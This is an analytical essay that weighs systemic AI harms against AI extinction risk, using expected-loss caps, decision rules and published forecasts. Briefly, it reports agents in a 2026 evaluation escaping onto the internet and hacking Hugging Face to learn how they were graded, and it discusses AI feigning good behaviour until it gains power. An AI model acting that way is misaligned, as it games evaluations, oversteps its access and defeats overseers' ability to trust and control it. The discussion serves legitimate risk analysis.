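Harm that is already happening can't be undone later, but a few more years may show whether AI threatens extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. Their example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements later resolved the uncertainty.

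Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend now and another $1 billion in ten years. Work on systemic harms saves $20 billion if it starts now and $10 billion if it starts in ten years. The extinction risk has a 10% chance of being real, in which case $1 billion of prevention saves $300 billion. In ten years the foundation will know whether the risk is real.

The foundation saves more by funding systemic work first, even though the first $1 billion would save more on average if spent on prevention. Prevention now saves $30 billion on average, and systemic work later brings the total to $40 billion. In the opposite order, systemic work now saves $20 billion. Ten years on, the foundation funds prevention only if the risk is real, which adds $30 billion on average, and otherwise funds more systemic work, which adds $9 billion on average. The total is $59 billion.

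Waiting is less attractive if prevention might come too late. Let w be the chance of this, given that the risk is real. The plan that starts with systemic harms then saves 59 − 30w billion dollars and remains the better one as long as w is below 63%. The foundation needs more confidence that prevention will still be in time when there is more to lose. If prevention would save $3 trillion instead of $300 billion, the two plans save 310 and 329 − 300w billion dollars, and waiting is better only if w is below about 6%.

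The size of w depends on when dangerous AI arrives and how long prevention takes. The forecasts Growiec and Prettner list for the arrival of transformative AI range from 2027 to 2047, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. Such AI need not cause extinction when it arrives. But if an international inspection system takes ten years to negotiate and build, anyone who expects to need one in 2032 is already late. In Jones's model, spending should also be faster when the danger is closer, because there are fewer years to spend the money. The best share in the original version is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away.

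The example also leaves out the cost of finding the answer. Astronomers resolved the uncertainty about YR4 by observing it with telescopes, and someone similarly has to pay for research into whether AI systems develop dangerous goals. This spending has to come early, even if most spending on prevention can wait. Narayanan and Kapoor support it. They want more funding for research on risks and better monitoring of AI in use, and they advise policymakers to be ready to change course.

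*The Paradox of Doom* points out that a higher risk of extinction also makes people less willing to wait for benefits, because it raises the discount rate. At a risk of 1% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps 90% of its value, and at 5% it keeps only 60%. This favours programmes that deliver benefits quickly, such as wage insurance for displaced workers. But the effect is far too small to offset a fivefold rise in the risk that prevention could remove.

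### Whether the two goals compete

Some policies reduce both kinds of loss. Narayanan and Kapoor say that transparency, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers are helpful whatever the future of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses making companies legally liable for the harm their AI does, a proposal from the AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on present harms. An essay in TIME makes the same case for independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch AI systems that escape human control.

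A policy that reduces both harms can be the best choice even if it isn't the most effective against either. At the reference cap, the two expected losses are equal. Suppose $1 billion spent on a specialised programme removes 0.1% of the loss it targets, saving $10 billion. If the same money funds an audit programme that works 60% as well against each loss, it saves $12 billion in total. Funders can therefore choose the audit programme without first settling which harm ranks higher.

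Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues that several policies could satisfy both camps on their own terms, though none would be easy to achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise name transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement, but complain that the federal government has yet to take concrete action on any of them.

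Other policies reduce one loss by adding to the other. The clearest case is a ban on open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose partly because it would reduce competition. If a ban added 5% to a systemic loss of $10 trillion, it would cost $500 billion, and to be worth that it would have to lower the probability of extinction, p, by at least 1 in 166,000. That reduction is 5% of the risk if p is at the reference cap, but only 0.6% if p is 0.1%. People who disagree about p will therefore disagree about the ban even if they agree about everything else.

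Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a ban would achieve much. They think the best models are at most a few months ahead of the publicly available ones, and that a government could enforce a ban only with ever wider powers over what people may publish. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also opposes relying on bans, but sees the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to build defences before dangerous abilities spread. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how governments use it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers release models openly where they can manage the risks, and governments invest in preparing for misuse.

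Even where policies don't conflict, the two causes might compete for attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that stories of extinction divert policymakers and money from harms people can already observe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They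 did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

In the second experiment, however, the same items lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

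The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which overstates the result. Participants could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines is also a weak test of what years of news coverage might do.

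Direct evidence about money is scarce. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, but this took money from work on systemic harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there. If that were true of one dollar in five, each dollar for preventing extinction would take 20 cents from systemic work. The diversion would then do net harm only if the probability of extinction were below a fifth of the ordinary next-dollar cap. With a tractability ratio of one, that threshold is 0.0024%, or about 1 in 41,500.

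## What the ranking's defenders say about probability

A cap on the probability of extinction doesn't settle anything until someone compares it with an estimate of that probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has an estimate that a government should use. They set out their reasons in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and repeated them briefly in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction from AI because they think these forecasts have no basis that a sceptic would have to accept. They largely agree that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies making forecasts.

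### Past cases, models and judgement

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who make up a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

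A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests. No such model exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

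The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the forecasting tournament they consider the best of its kind, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from skilled forecasters, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Participants' reasons included few quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally killed everyone.

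The ranking's defenders also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't consider reasons why forecasters might guess too low, since people use high estimates to justify restrictions and so those are the estimates that need defending. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to allow a restriction, but a poor way to estimate a probability, because looking only for reasons the estimates are too high will push the answer down.

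### Whether track records can help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record can't justify trusting an unexplained estimate of a very rare event, because nobody can measure skill at predicting such events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better on a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score, another common measure.

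These numbers are so large mainly because the two people forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect the difference under the logarithmic rule. If all the events also have true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand are enough. It is also possible to detect people who habitually overestimate the chances of rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent disasters should expect about five of them, and if those estimates were right, the chance of seeing none would be under 1%.

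It is much harder to know whether skill at predicting floods or bankruptcies carries over to predicting human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody should believe a forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections. This is a better objection than the one that depends on the statistics of rare events.

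They add that scoring rules reward high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone with a wide range of estimates does best to report a figure towards the top. A note to the 2024 essay specifies that the best figure to report is the mean, though the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes. But the mean is the right figure for comparing expected losses, so someone who thinks that 1 in a million and 1% are equally credible should use about 0.5%.

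### Disputed values and the duty to justify

Some of the defenders' objections would remain even with better forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nobody can reliably count the benefits lost when a policy restricts AI, and that a policy meant to prevent catastrophe could make one more likely. How bad extinction would be also depends on moral views, as the dispute over Pascal's wager shows.

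Their political objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government bans open-weight models, it has to justify the ban to the people and companies who lose by it with more than a forecaster's hunch. They don't see how a cost-benefit analysis could measure the harm of breaking this principle. They report that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

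Kapoor and Narayanan developed the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government's action "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification has to be. They cite the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption, which it feared would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

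Someone could accept all of this and still think extinction quite likely, because the principle limits what governments may do about a danger, however large the danger is. It also has little bearing on budgets, since paying for AI safety research restricts nobody. And it applies to some remedies for systemic harms. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts, and reasonable people can reject the beliefs behind that too. They can partly answer this objection, because anyone can check whether newspapers are closing, while nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction.

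### Speculative risk

A speculative risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term, may turn out to be zero. The asteroid YR4 was already either on course to hit the Earth or not, and astronomers gave a 2% estimate of an impact only because they didn't know its path well enough. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, much of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, and more observation would do little to remove it.

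Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of AI's risks. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that people give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. A more capable system might pretend to be well behaved until it had enough power to stop. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

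Even when a risk may be zero, expected loss depends on its average probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger from misalignment is real, and a 1% chance of extinction over twenty years if it is. The probability of extinction is then 0.1%, about eight times the reference cap. To stay below the cap, the chance of extinction if the danger is real would have to be no more than 0.12%.

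The comparison with an asteroid also has a weakness. YR4's path did not depend on what the astronomers did next. AI is closer to nuclear war in this respect, because the danger depends partly on choices that developers and governments have yet to make. Even if researchers showed that AI systems develop dangerous goals, they might still not know whether anyone would give such a system the chance to act on them.

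The incidents of 2026 somewhat weaken the argument that unreliable systems never reach important work. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents misbehaved in a test, which is where Kapoor and Narayanan expect bad systems to fail. But the agents also broke into a real company before anyone had decided to trust them with important work.

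That essay, published in September 2026, rejects both the dismissiveness of cybersecurity experts and the fatalism of the AI safety community, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). It argues that AI safety cannot depend on alignment alone, and proposes adding human oversight and monitoring, AI systems that defend against attacks, and plans for recovering from attacks that succeed. The article adds that the essay's authors did not respond directly to an estimate by a safety lead at Anthropic that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years.

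### Remarks that resemble a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates, but their 2024 essay says that a 10% probability over a few decades would "obviously" be enough to make extinction a top priority for society. If "a few decades" means thirty years, this is equivalent to about 6.8% over twenty. It doesn't follow that 5% or 0.5% would be too low, so any threshold they hold could be far below 10%.

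They also consider a 1% risk of a catastrophe that puts billions of lives at stake. The expected harm would be so great, they write, that governments should raise spending on prevention by orders of magnitude and consider measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They mean this as a warning about trusting such numbers, but it shows that they accept what the arithmetic would imply if the 1% estimate were sound.

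The lowest figure comes from a remark about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan had put the probability of AI doom at 15% and called this a techno-optimist view. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that 15% was about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015%.

That is very close to the reference cap of 0.012%, but the match is a coincidence. The reference cap comes from round illustrative inputs, and the remark about Khan includes no time window or definition of doom. "About a thousandfold" could easily be wrong by a factor of several. They were also discussing who counts as an optimist, and someone who isn't optimistic enough to qualify could still rank systemic harms first. They have not stated any of these figures as a cap.

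Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they agreed with this forecast, they would change their priorities and support making the safe transition to such AI a global priority. The site, however, defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will probably pass these exams, but think passing is weak evidence of what it can do outside them.

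### If AI is not normal technology

Their ranking depends on AI being normal technology, so it can be right on its own terms and still be a bad guide for a government that isn't sure of the condition. Let c be the government's credence that the normal view is wrong, and d the probability of extinction if it is. If there is no extinction risk when the normal view is right, the overall probability is c × d, and the ranking requires

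c ≤ cap / d.

With a cap of 0.012% and d at 1%, the government can rank systemic harms first only if c is at most 1.2%. If d is 10%, the limit is 0.12%, so the government would have to be 99.88% sure that AI is normal technology. Higher caps leave more room for doubt:

| Probability of extinction if the normal view is wrong | Largest c at the reference cap, 0.012% | Largest c at a cap of 0.19% (cost of a 15% markup) | Largest c at a cap of 0.51% (1% chance of permanent tyranny) |
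|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 19% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0.024% | 0.38% | 1.0% |

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "cannot be certain" of their predictions, that they aim to describe the median outcome, and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Taken literally, a median leaves a 50% chance of something more transformative. In most of those outcomes, AI could still be a normal technology that spreads faster than they expect. But for c to be 1.2%, the normal view would have to fail in only about one in 40 of them, and for c to be 0.12%, in only about one in 400.

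The ranking's defenders could reply that their central thesis is modest enough to be almost certain. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reduces it to the claim that a long causal chain separates AI's abilities from its effects, which gives people many chances to step in, and calls this "a very weak claim". Being 98.8% sure of it seems reasonable. But a claim this weak doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because people could have many chances to prevent one and miss them all. This version of the thesis therefore doesn't justify setting the risk to zero when the normal view is right.

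Misuse is another reason not to set it to zero. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in the May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they forecast slow economic change because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Their case against catastrophic misuse can't rely on that delay, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations. It depends instead on defenders keeping up with attackers. If the chance that defenders fail and everyone dies is 0.006%, that uses up half the reference cap, and with d at 1% the largest c falls from 1.2% to 0.6%.

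The same essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts most of Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but rejects their view of risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he asks whether AI is normal. By their summary, he answers that it is not, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions. So someone can agree with them about jobs without accepting a low c for catastrophe.

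Other critics reject the thesis as a whole. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become able to do things that the normal view assumes it can't. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group's view matters even to a government that doubts it. If the government gives the group a 5% chance of being right, and extinction a 10% chance in that case, the overall probability is 0.5%, about forty times the reference cap.

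Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can attach a meaningful credence to a whole worldview. They take the possibility of error seriously, but they respond to it through their choice of policies and do not try to calculate c. For example, they advise governments to be cautious about promoting open models, because doing so could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### The argument in 2026

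The debate intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) answered that AI is already doing harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. The newsletter In Other News (2026) called everyday harms from generative AI both far more likely and more dangerous than extinction by a rogue AI.

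Saying that everyday harms are "far more likely" than extinction does not by itself cap the probability of extinction. Those harms are certain because they are already happening, but a certain loss can be much smaller than an uncertain one. Calling them "more dangerous" does imply a cap if it means that their expected loss is larger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, instead compares AI killing humanity with people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". The second danger includes both surveillance and weapons that could kill everyone, so someone could agree with Franzen and still believe that the risk of extinction is high.

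Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, comes closest to the form of the cap. Benthall defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value exposed to it and by that value's vulnerability. This is an expected loss with the probability split into two factors. Benthall grants that the exposure is enormous, since it could include every human life until the Sun burns out, but says that more mundane losses are far more likely. The post gives no numbers to complete the comparison.

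Its more useful argument is that in many extinction scenarios, an engineered virus or a nuclear war kills people, and AI only makes it easier to cause or brings it forward. Benthall concludes that anyone serious about these dangers should want stronger public health institutions, whether or not AI is involved. The cap should therefore apply only to the extinction risk that AI adds, which is also the fair way to count bias. If the risk from engineered viruses over twenty years is 0.08% without AI and 0.10% with it, AI adds 0.02 percentage points, which is a fifth of the total but still above the reference cap.

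On the other side, Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, writes that extinction could be more likely than not and that preventing it should be "an overriding priority". At a probability of 50%, the ranking would hold only if AI's systemic harms were as bad as extinction. Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

Krueger also argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The formula for the cap already accounts for this by multiplying the systemic loss by 1 − p. At a 50% risk, that halves the value of preventing systemic harms, and people would still benefit from the work for as long as they survived. Krueger's very high estimate of the probability of extinction is what makes it an overriding priority.

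### Whether refusing to calculate implies a cap

Critics of the refusal to state a probability can say that it changes nothing in practice. A government has to divide its money and attention, and if it gives little to preventing extinction, it acts as if the probability were low. On this view, every budget implies an upper limit on the probability of extinction, and it is better to state that limit and argue about it.

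Defenders can answer that a probability can be inferred from a budget only if the government chose the budget by comparing expected losses. A judge who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty may still acquit because the law requires stronger proof, so an acquittal doesn't show that the judge believed the defendant innocent. A government that refuses to restrict AI may likewise be applying a standard of proof.

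This answer is sound, but it applies better to restrictions than to the ranking itself. Calling one set of risks "far more important" than another is a comparison, and a standard of proof does not explain why one is larger. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay argues that if the evidence is too weak to show that restrictions on AI are needed, it is also too weak to support the essay's claim that they would probably increase the risk. The reader agrees that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but suggests that they should also help if it is high.

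Another reader asks what the probability is supposed to assume. Forecasts of asteroid strikes leave out human attempts to deflect the asteroid, and climate forecasts can assume that nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells. A forecaster can still state which precautions a figure assumes, so the reader goes too far in thinking that this makes the probabilities useless. But the problem does affect the reference cap, because a probability of 0.01% that depends on heavy safety spending is below the cap, and cutting the spending on those grounds could push the probability back above it.

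### A probability between zero and 10%

Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of extinction is between zero and 10%, and gives no reason to prefer one value to another. In the reference case, the expected loss from extinction is then between zero and $8,300 trillion, compared with about $10 trillion for systemic harms. Suppose also that $1 billion removes 0.1% of whichever loss it targets. Spending it on systemic harms then saves about $10 billion, while spending it on extinction saves between zero and $8.3 trillion.

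Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are this vague:

| Rule | What comes first if the range is 0 to 10% | When systemic harms come first |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only if every probability in the range agrees | Neither | Top of the range is below 0.012% |
| Prepare for the worst case | Extinction | Top of the range is below 0.012% |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | Extinction | Top of the range is below 0.024% |
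| Average the two ends of the range | Depends on the weights | The 10% end gets a weight below 0.12% |

Regret here means how much more the better choice would have saved. Funding extinction prevention risks a regret of $10 billion, if the danger turns out to be zero. Funding systemic work risks a regret of almost $8.3 trillion. If the $1 billion could be split, someone trying to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible would put only about $1.2 million into systemic work.

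The first rule helps defenders most. Probabilities below the cap favour prioritising systemic harms and those above it favour prioritising extinction, so the rule allows either choice. A government that funds systemic work therefore does not show that it puts the probability of extinction below the cap. But because the rule allows either choice, it does not support the claim that systemic harms matter more.

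Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Wage insurance and safety research both meet these criteria, so the criteria don't put either first and imply no cap on the probability of extinction.

Licensing powerful AI isn't a robust policy, because it would concentrate the market if AI is normal technology. Having no licences can also fail the robustness test. If the extinction risk is 10% and licences would cut it by a tenth, going without them means an expected loss of $830 trillion. Both options therefore fail on robustness alone. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and a person could accept that principle whatever probability they assign to extinction.

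No such burden applies to allocating money and attention, so there defenders of the ranking have to show that the top of the range of extinction probabilities should be lower. Showing that forecasts are unreliable isn't enough, because that leaves a wide range that still includes high values. Defenders need positive reasons to think extinction is improbable, such as the claims that people will remain in control of AI and that defences outside the model will hold.

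## The caps side by side and against published extinction estimates

The caps derived so far range from a few per cent down to fractions with dozens of zeros after the decimal point. Each row below changes one assumption in the reference case.

| Assumption changed | Value used | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference case) | $10 trillion against 8.3 billion deaths at $10 million each | 0.012% |
| Systemic loss: bias alone | $1 trillion | 0.0012% |
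| Systemic loss: market power alone | 1% of world output for twenty years | 0.03% |
| Systemic loss: job loss alone | 100 million workers each lose pay and a year of life | 0.033% to 0.037% |
| Systemic loss: democracy alone | Countries with a tenth of world output lose income and freedom | 0.048% |
| Permanent tyranny | 1% chance of losing half the value of the future | 0.51% |
| Value of a life: world incomes | $1.3 million | 0.09% |
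| Value of a life: Posner | $50,000 | 2.4% |
| Utility in place of dollars | A year of life is worth six years' consumption | 0.035% |
| Mild aversion to mass death | Deaths raised to the power 1.2 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Future: expected births | 30 billion more people | 0.0026% |
| Future: constant risk | 1 in 6 per century | 0.002% |
| Future: danger ends after this century | 0.01% per century from then on | 1 in 83 million |
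| Future: Bostrom's scenario | 10¹⁶ lives | 1 in 10 billion |
| Future: digital minds | 10⁴⁵ lives | 10⁻³⁹ |
| Next dollar does more against systemic harms | Tractability ratio of 100 | 1.2% |
| Next dollar does more against extinction | Tractability ratio of 1/100 | 1 in 830,000 |
| "Far more important" means ten times | Systemic loss at least ten times the extinction loss | 0.0012% |

### Which assumptions matter most

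When the cap is small, it is close to one group of factors divided by another. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, in which each assumption adds or subtracts its own number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

log₁₀ cap ≈ log₁₀ S + log₁₀ T − log₁₀ N − log₁₀ V − log₁₀ F.

S is the systemic loss in dollars and T is the tractability ratio, which is 1 in a ranking by size. N is the number of people alive, V is the value of one life, and F is the factor by which counting future generations multiplies the extinction loss. In the reference case the sum is 13 + 0 − 9.92 − 7 − 0 = −3.92, so the cap is 10^−3.92, or 0.012%.

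Estimates of the systemic loss span two orders of magnitude, from $1 trillion to $100 trillion. Estimates of the value of a life span about two and a half, from Posner's $50,000 to the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, but only one without Posner's figure. The tractability ratio spans four if it can be anywhere from 1/100 to 100. Counting future people changes the result by less than one order of magnitude if 30 billion more people will be born, by six in Bostrom's scenario, and by 35 with digital minds. Anyone who counts the largest futures in full can ignore the other terms, but tractability is the largest uncertainty for anyone who leaves those futures out.

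If the future is excluded, the three ranges add up to 8.5 orders of magnitude, but the cap would vary that much only if every input were at its extreme at once. If the errors are independent, the combined range is √(2² + 2.5² + 4²), or about 5.1 orders. Knowing the exact size of the systemic loss would reduce this only to 4.7, while narrowing the tractability ratio from four orders to two would reduce it to 3.8. The choice between $10 million and $14.2 million per life moves the cap by 0.15 of an order.

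Permanent tyranny can't be included in this calculation because it adds to the cap instead of multiplying it. In Bostrom's scenario, a 1% chance of losing half the value of the future to tyranny raises the cap from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 200.

Two people can disagree enormously without either choosing an extreme value for everything:

| Input | Favourable to the ranking | Unfavourable | Difference in orders of magnitude |
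|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic loss | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | 2.0 |
| Value of a life | $1.3 million | $10 million | 0.9 |
| Future | Only people now alive | Constant risk of 1 in 6 per century | 0.8 |
| Cap, ranking by size | 0.92% | 1 in 500,000 | 3.7 |
| Tractability ratio | 10 | 1/10 | 2.0 |
| Cap, ranking by the next dollar | 8.5% | 1 in 5 million | 5.6 |

The favourable cap is about 4,600 times the unfavourable one when harms are ranked by size, and about 420,000 times when they are ranked by the value of the next dollar spent. An extinction probability of 0.1% would be well below the favourable cap but hundreds or thousands of times the unfavourable one.

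### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

Much of the debate still relies on two older sets of estimates. In 2022, the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the one that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. Its participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists their main forecasts for AI:

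| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

"Extinction" in the tournament meant a world population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so it includes extinction. Forecasts varied widely around the medians. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more for extinction by 2100, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

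The other set comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents assumed that AI would one day outperform people at every task, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Three other questions were more direct and had medians of 5% or 10%, but they covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they don't isolate extinction.

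The same researchers also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and bias ranked just above a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals. This resembles the ranking of systemic harms first, yet the group's median estimate for extinction or disempowerment is far above almost every cap. The answers could still be consistent, because the thirty-year limit applied only to the question about concern, and respondents may have expected the worst dangers to come later. Grace and colleagues also note that "concern" could reflect how bad a scenario is, how likely it is, or both.

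### Matching the window

Most published estimates cover a period other than twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over n years becomes

1 − (1 − P)^(20/n)

over twenty. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 covered 78 years, so it converts to about 0.098%. That is just above the cap of 0.09% for lives valued at world incomes.

But these forecasters put less than a tenth of the risk before 2050, so they did not expect it to be constant. If we spread the risk evenly only between neighbouring forecast dates, the twenty years from the end of 2026 get about 0.024%, well below 0.09%. Whether the ranking holds at that cap therefore depends on which of their forecasts we convert. The second conversion is better because it uses what they said about timing. The two methods give similar results for the domain experts, 0.78% and 0.87%.

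We could instead keep the forecasts as they are and calculate the cap over the same periods. At $500 billion of systemic loss a year, the cap is 0.005% for the period to 2030, 0.017% to 2050 and 0.047% to 2100. The superforecasters' probability is a fiftieth of the cap for 2030, nearly twice the cap for 2050 and eight times the cap for 2100. On these forecasts, a government that looked only as far as 2030 could accept the ranking while one that planned for the whole century rejected it, even though each had compared the forecast with the cap for the same period.

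Discounting can also change which harm ranks first when the two are close. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* values removing 1% of the AI extinction risk before 2050 at $89 billion worldwide, so removing all of it would be worth $8.9 trillion. That is slightly less than the $10 trillion systemic loss in the reference case, even though the 0.03% extinction probability is above the reference cap. The post uses $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, and assumes all the deaths come at the end of the period.

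Restating an estimate carelessly can shorten its time window by years. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes the Anthropic safety lead's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", then calls it a chance of destruction by 2030. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, but over four years it is 2.6% a year. Over twenty years, the total risk would be 19% at the first rate and 41% at the second.

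Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions one AI researcher who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without a time horizon. Even if that risk were spread over a thousand years at a constant annual rate, it would be 1.4% in twenty years, above nearly all the caps. Klainerman also mentions an OpenAI researcher's reported figure of 70% within three years, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Comparing it with a cap would require multiplying it by the chance that governments and companies do neither, then adding the chance that they act and extinction happens anyway.

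### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The closest successor to the tournament is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median probabilities, from the May and June 2026 round, that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. They are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

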